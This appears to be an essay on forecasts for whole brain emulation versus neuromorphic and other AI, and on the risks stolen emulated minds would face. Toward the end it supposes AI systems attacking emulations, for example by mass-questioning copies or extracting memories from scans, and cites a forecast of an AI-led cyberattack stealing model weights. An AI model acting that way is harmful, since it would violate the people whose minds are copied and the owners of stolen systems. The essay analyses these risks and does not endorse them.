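Long-range forecasts in this field have a poor record. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looked back at essays that neuroscientists published in 2014 and concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. The forecasts for small animals can be tested first. Schons expects a fly or fish by about 2034, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect even a worm until 2045. If 2034 passes without a convincing emulation of a fly or fish, Schons's dates for mice and humans will look too early as well.

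Forecasters also disagree with Sandberg about overshoot. In June 2026, 41 forecasters gave a median answer of $5,306 to Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, a question about the cost of an hour of subjective time. A $1 million computer that runs non-stop for five years costs about $23 an hour before electricity, so $5,306 an hour corresponds to a computer costing about $230 million and an overshoot of 0.004. At that hourly cost, nobody would steal a copy to do ordinary office work.

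The forecast price is hard to reconcile with the forecast date. Renting 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs only $40,000 an hour today. If computing per dollar doubled every two years until 2073, the same computing would cost less than one cent an hour. Forecasters who expect both the price and the date must think that emulation needs far more computing than simulating simple neurons does, or that computing will stop getting cheaper. The two questions also had different numbers of participants, so the forecasts may come from people who disagree with each other.

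Schons's date is for a generic human brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many people, so he expects the first emulations not to preserve anyone's memories and personality. A generic emulation would have no bank password to reveal and no family to blackmail, but if it could learn, someone could still force it to work. An emulation of a real person that couldn't learn would be useless for most jobs but could give away secrets. Which threat comes first depends on whether scientists learn to model how neural connections change before they can capture one particular person's connections.

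## Would neuromorphic or other AI arrive first?

The brain learns by changing its neural connections, and AI companies could use the rules that govern those changes without copying anybody. This is the main reason to expect emulation research to produce neuromorphic AI first. An engineer may need only one good idea from the brain to improve an AI system, while scientists must know almost everything that matters about a person's brain, including its particular connections, to copy that person.

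Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage included in *brain emulation*, an online index of book extracts. He warned that a push for emulation might instead yield AI that mimics "some aspects of cortical organization" but doesn't reproduce neurons faithfully enough to count as an emulation. He went further in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation the same year. There he wrote, without giving a numerical probability, that the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a distorted copy of a human mind.

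A made-up example shows how large the head start could be. Suppose that copying a person takes ten discoveries about the brain, and that scientists have an independent 50% chance of making each one by 2050. The chance that they make all ten is about 0.1%. If any three are enough to build a useful new kind of AI, the chance that they make at least three is about 95%. The example assumes that three discoveries would help engineers who already have good methods, and critics of the argument doubt this.

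Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with neuromorphic AI and with AI built from scratch. Bostrom had called neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three, because it would be messier than AI built from scratch and so harder to give the right goals. Eth would prefer emulation to come first.

Even if emulation came first, Bostrom points out, the world would still face a second transition, from emulations to more powerful AI. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and emulation carries a 10% risk. Developing emulation first is then safer overall only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 11%.

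### Is emulation research harmful?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, bases its conclusion on the same argument. It accepts that a finished emulation could be a great help, since it would be a powerful mind with human values. But it predicts that any project that gets close will first make partial emulations, such as an accurate model of a patch of cortex, and that AI companies will take whatever is useful. On this view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and a project that makes progress will most likely stop somewhere in that range.

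Machine learning could make this worse. When researchers can't measure how part of a brain works, they can train that part of the model until the whole model performs well. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this for the fly's visual system. They took the connections from a wiring map, trained the unknown properties of the neurons until the network could detect motion, and found that many simulated neurons then responded much as real ones do. According to the post, such training would probably improve a human brain model's abilities faster than its likeness to the original person. The result might act like that person for 30 seconds and then drift into something less human, which might not matter to an AI company.

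The post also mentions Flourish, a company that it says has $500 million in funding. One of the company's neuroscientists wants to collect brain data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

One reply is that engineers might run a brain without understanding it. Hanson compares emulation to moving software between computers. A programmer who writes an emulator for the old machine's basic instructions can run its programs on the new machine without knowing how they work. If brains are like this, an emulation project might have no theory of intelligence for AI companies to take. *Superintelligence 18*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, leaves open how much understanding emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes copying low-level functions without much understanding, while the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth describes an approach that relies heavily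 on theories of how the brain thinks.

The post's answer is that a team able to copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex sooner, and others could then train the piece. A commenter doubts that anyone will copy a brain without understanding it, because even the fastest modern computer couldn't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong in real time. The comparison makes brains look a little harder to simulate than they are, since Pong's circuits switched millions of times a second and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times. But it shows why a project short of computing power would look for shortcuts, and finding them would require learning what the parts do.

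Another reply is that AI has so far taken little from detailed brain maps. Image-recognition networks drew on experiments with cats' visual cortex from around 1960, but today's language models came mostly from training ever larger networks on text. The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has been public for years, and there is no sign that any leading AI model uses it. The post grants that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer much. If that's right, the history isn't evidence for or against the argument.

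The same commenter agrees that a project to build full human emulations would be harmful, but defends mapping the brain's connections. Language models are already very good at using what people know, so the dangerous discovery would be how the brain works out new things, and a static map would reveal little about that. The commenter is more interested in the parts of the brain that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. These contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories characterise about ten a year, so finishing at that rate would take centuries. A map could show which groups to study first, and the results might help engineers give AI kinder motives.

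Some supporters of emulation see the transfer of ideas as a benefit. Schons describes brain models as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. If the tool works as he hopes, AI companies would clearly want to use it.

### Other AI and Hanson's assumption

A mechanism borrowed from the brain speeds up AI only if it does something that engineers can't already do, and there are far fewer such things now than in 2014. AI that owes almost nothing to emulation research may therefore arrive before emulation does.

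Hanson assumed the opposite order. In *The Age of Em* he expects emulations within about a century, with other AI still "less than halfway to human level abilities" when they arrive. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years, and a typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, a century of work would cover 25% to 50% of the distance. The assumption matters to his forecast because it leaves a long period in which employers need emulations for most jobs.

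By December 2026 the assumption was hard to defend. Todd (2026) collects several measures in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, reached 94% by September 2026. In April the best models succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. By October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

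On other measures AI has further to go. Workers used it for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd sees no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Hanson was thinking about machines that can do almost all human jobs, which AI in 2026 can't. But his claim is about AI at the time emulations arrive, which even Schons puts no earlier than the late 2040s. For Hanson to be right that emulations come first, AI progress would have to slow drastically for more than twenty years, or emulations would have to arrive much sooner than almost anyone expects.

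### Which way have forecasters erred?

Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, usually by a year or less.

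Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025. He thinks he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024 and misread small improvements. On the curve scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

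The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI was already solving hundreds of important open problems in 2026.

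Although some forecasts of AI progress were too slow, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts made for a single year were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters most for the security of digital minds.

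*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly, overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

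Forecasters have tended to expect brain simulation too early. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that he could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped found, ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing one. If AI continues to progress faster than forecast and brain emulation more slowly, the gap between their arrivals will be even wider than the usual forecasts imply.

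### Comparing the forecasts

A March 2026 copy of a Metaculus page, kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki, puts the first general AI system in September 2032, 41 years before Metaculus's date for human emulation. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test and assemble a car from instructions. The same article reports that the forecast had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, so these dates can change quickly.

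In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave emulation a 1.5% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. In the autumn of 2025, their forecast was 1.3%.

Opinion was more divided when AI was less advanced. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of those at a conference on general AI included emulation among them, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

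Nobody appears to have published a forecast of when neuromorphic AI will arrive on its own. The closest is a question in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, about which kind of computer system will be the first to have conscious experience. One option grouped neuromorphic computers with quantum computers and anything else that didn't fit the other categories.

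| Route | Source | Question | Answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Metaculus, 2025 | When will someone first emulate a whole human brain? | Median November 2073 | 173 forecasters |
| Emulation | Metaculus, 2025 | Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 1.3% | 434 forecasters |
| Emulation | *Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025 | Will the first conscious computer system be a brain simulation? | Median 15% | Up to 67 experts |
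| Neuromorphic AI | No forecast found | When will it reach human level? | None | Nobody |
| Neuromorphic, quantum or other | *Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025 | Will the first conscious computer system be of this kind? | Median 10% | Up to 67 experts |
| Machine learning | *Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025 | Will the first conscious computer system be of this kind? | Median 50% | Up to 67 experts |
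| Other AI | Metaculus, copied by Longterm Wiki, 2026 | When will someone announce the first general AI system? | September 2032 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Other AI | AI researchers, in Todd, 2024 | When will AI solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems? | Median about 2054 | More than 1,000 researchers |

The 15% and the 1.3% are estimates of different things. Someone could be sure that ordinary AI will reach human ability first and still doubt that it will be conscious, in which case an emulation might be the first conscious machine. Caviola and Saad's experts rated brain simulations as the most likely to be capable of consciousness in principle, at 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning. They expected machine learning to produce a conscious machine first mainly because companies are already spending so much on it. Their median estimate of the chance that no conscious computer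 will ever exist was 20%.

The survey probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. It also took place in early 2025, before most of the progress that Todd describes.

### If other AI comes first

The first minds that thieves can copy will then not be emulations of particular people. In a sense this has already happened, since thieves can steal the weights of AI models. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. Companies and courts will first deal with mind theft in cases where the victim is a business, and they may handle the theft of emulated people the same way.

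If AI systems can suffer, there could be many victims long before anyone emulates a human. Caviola and Saad asked experts how fast digital minds would multiply if the first were a machine-learning system that arrived by 2040. The median expert thought their combined capacity to be benefited or harmed would match that of 1,000 humans within a year and a billion humans within five years. One reason was that anyone with enough computing power to train the first such system could run many copies of it.

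Cheap AI would also remove most of the profit from forced labour. If AI does an hour's work for $2 and an emulation costs $10 an hour to run, a thief who puts a stolen copy to work loses $8 an hour. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, puts forward the similar view that something more productive would replace emulations almost as soon as they existed. Thieves would then steal emulations mainly for their secrets, for blackmail or out of cruelty.

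But an honest emulation couldn't earn its living either. If Ana can't make 10 an hour, she must rely on savings, relatives or the state to pay for her hardware, and she has no money left for encryption or a second host. She would be safer from slavers, but would depend more on whoever runs her computer.

If AI arrives before emulations, it could attack them from their first day. It could question thousands of copies at once and compare their answers, or learn to find memories in a brain scan without running it. People who had stored their scans years earlier could not change what was in them. Defenders could use AI too, and a 41-year gap would give them a long time to rewrite and verify the software that emulations need.

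Defenders may not get 41 years, because AI could speed up emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) proposes using AI to search the neuroscience literature and offering prizes for AI that labels brain images. Several of Caviola and Saad's experts thought AI could bring emulation forward. If general AI came in 2032 and cut the remaining work to five years, emulation would arrive in 2037, leaving defenders five years to prepare. Laboratory work on brain tissue would probably make emulation take longer.

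Neuromorphic AI would add its own danger, because companies that had spent years building AI from brain mechanisms would have much of the knowledge needed to edit an emulation to make it obedient. They might also hold large collections of incomplete human brain scans, which thieves could steal and keep until someone learned to fill in the gaps.

### If emulation comes first

The first people to be emulated would be exposed before defences had been tested. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare them with the volunteers who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project. That project recruited many donors so that nobody could tell whose DNA it had used, but it still couldn't guarantee anonymity, and donors couldn't withdraw their data once it was public. Feygin and colleagues write that confidentiality is impossible for the first emulated person. They expect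 unwanted fame and possibly attacks by people who oppose artificial life. A thief would also know whose mind was on the server, and could prepare questions based on the person's public life.

Feygin and colleagues would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65, and would exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to take part. They would also train candidates before the scan, partly so that anyone with doubts could leave. These rules would help with consent but would not stop someone from copying the file.

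Emulations would also be worth more to slavers if they arrived before other advanced AI, since no AI could do their work more cheaply. Attackers would be humans or other emulations, whose motives and abilities people understand better than those of an advanced AI. That advantage would last only until Bostrom's second transition, when advanced AI arrives. By then, large numbers of human minds might be running on networked computers, where the new AI could reach them more directly than it could a brain inside a skull.

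The most likely way for emulation to arrive first is for governments to halt AI development. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulation would matter mainly if a global moratorium on AI gave it time to mature, and considers such a moratorium unlikely. Inspectors would have to monitor the world's large data centres to enforce one, and this monitoring would also help them catch anyone running large numbers of stolen emulated workers.
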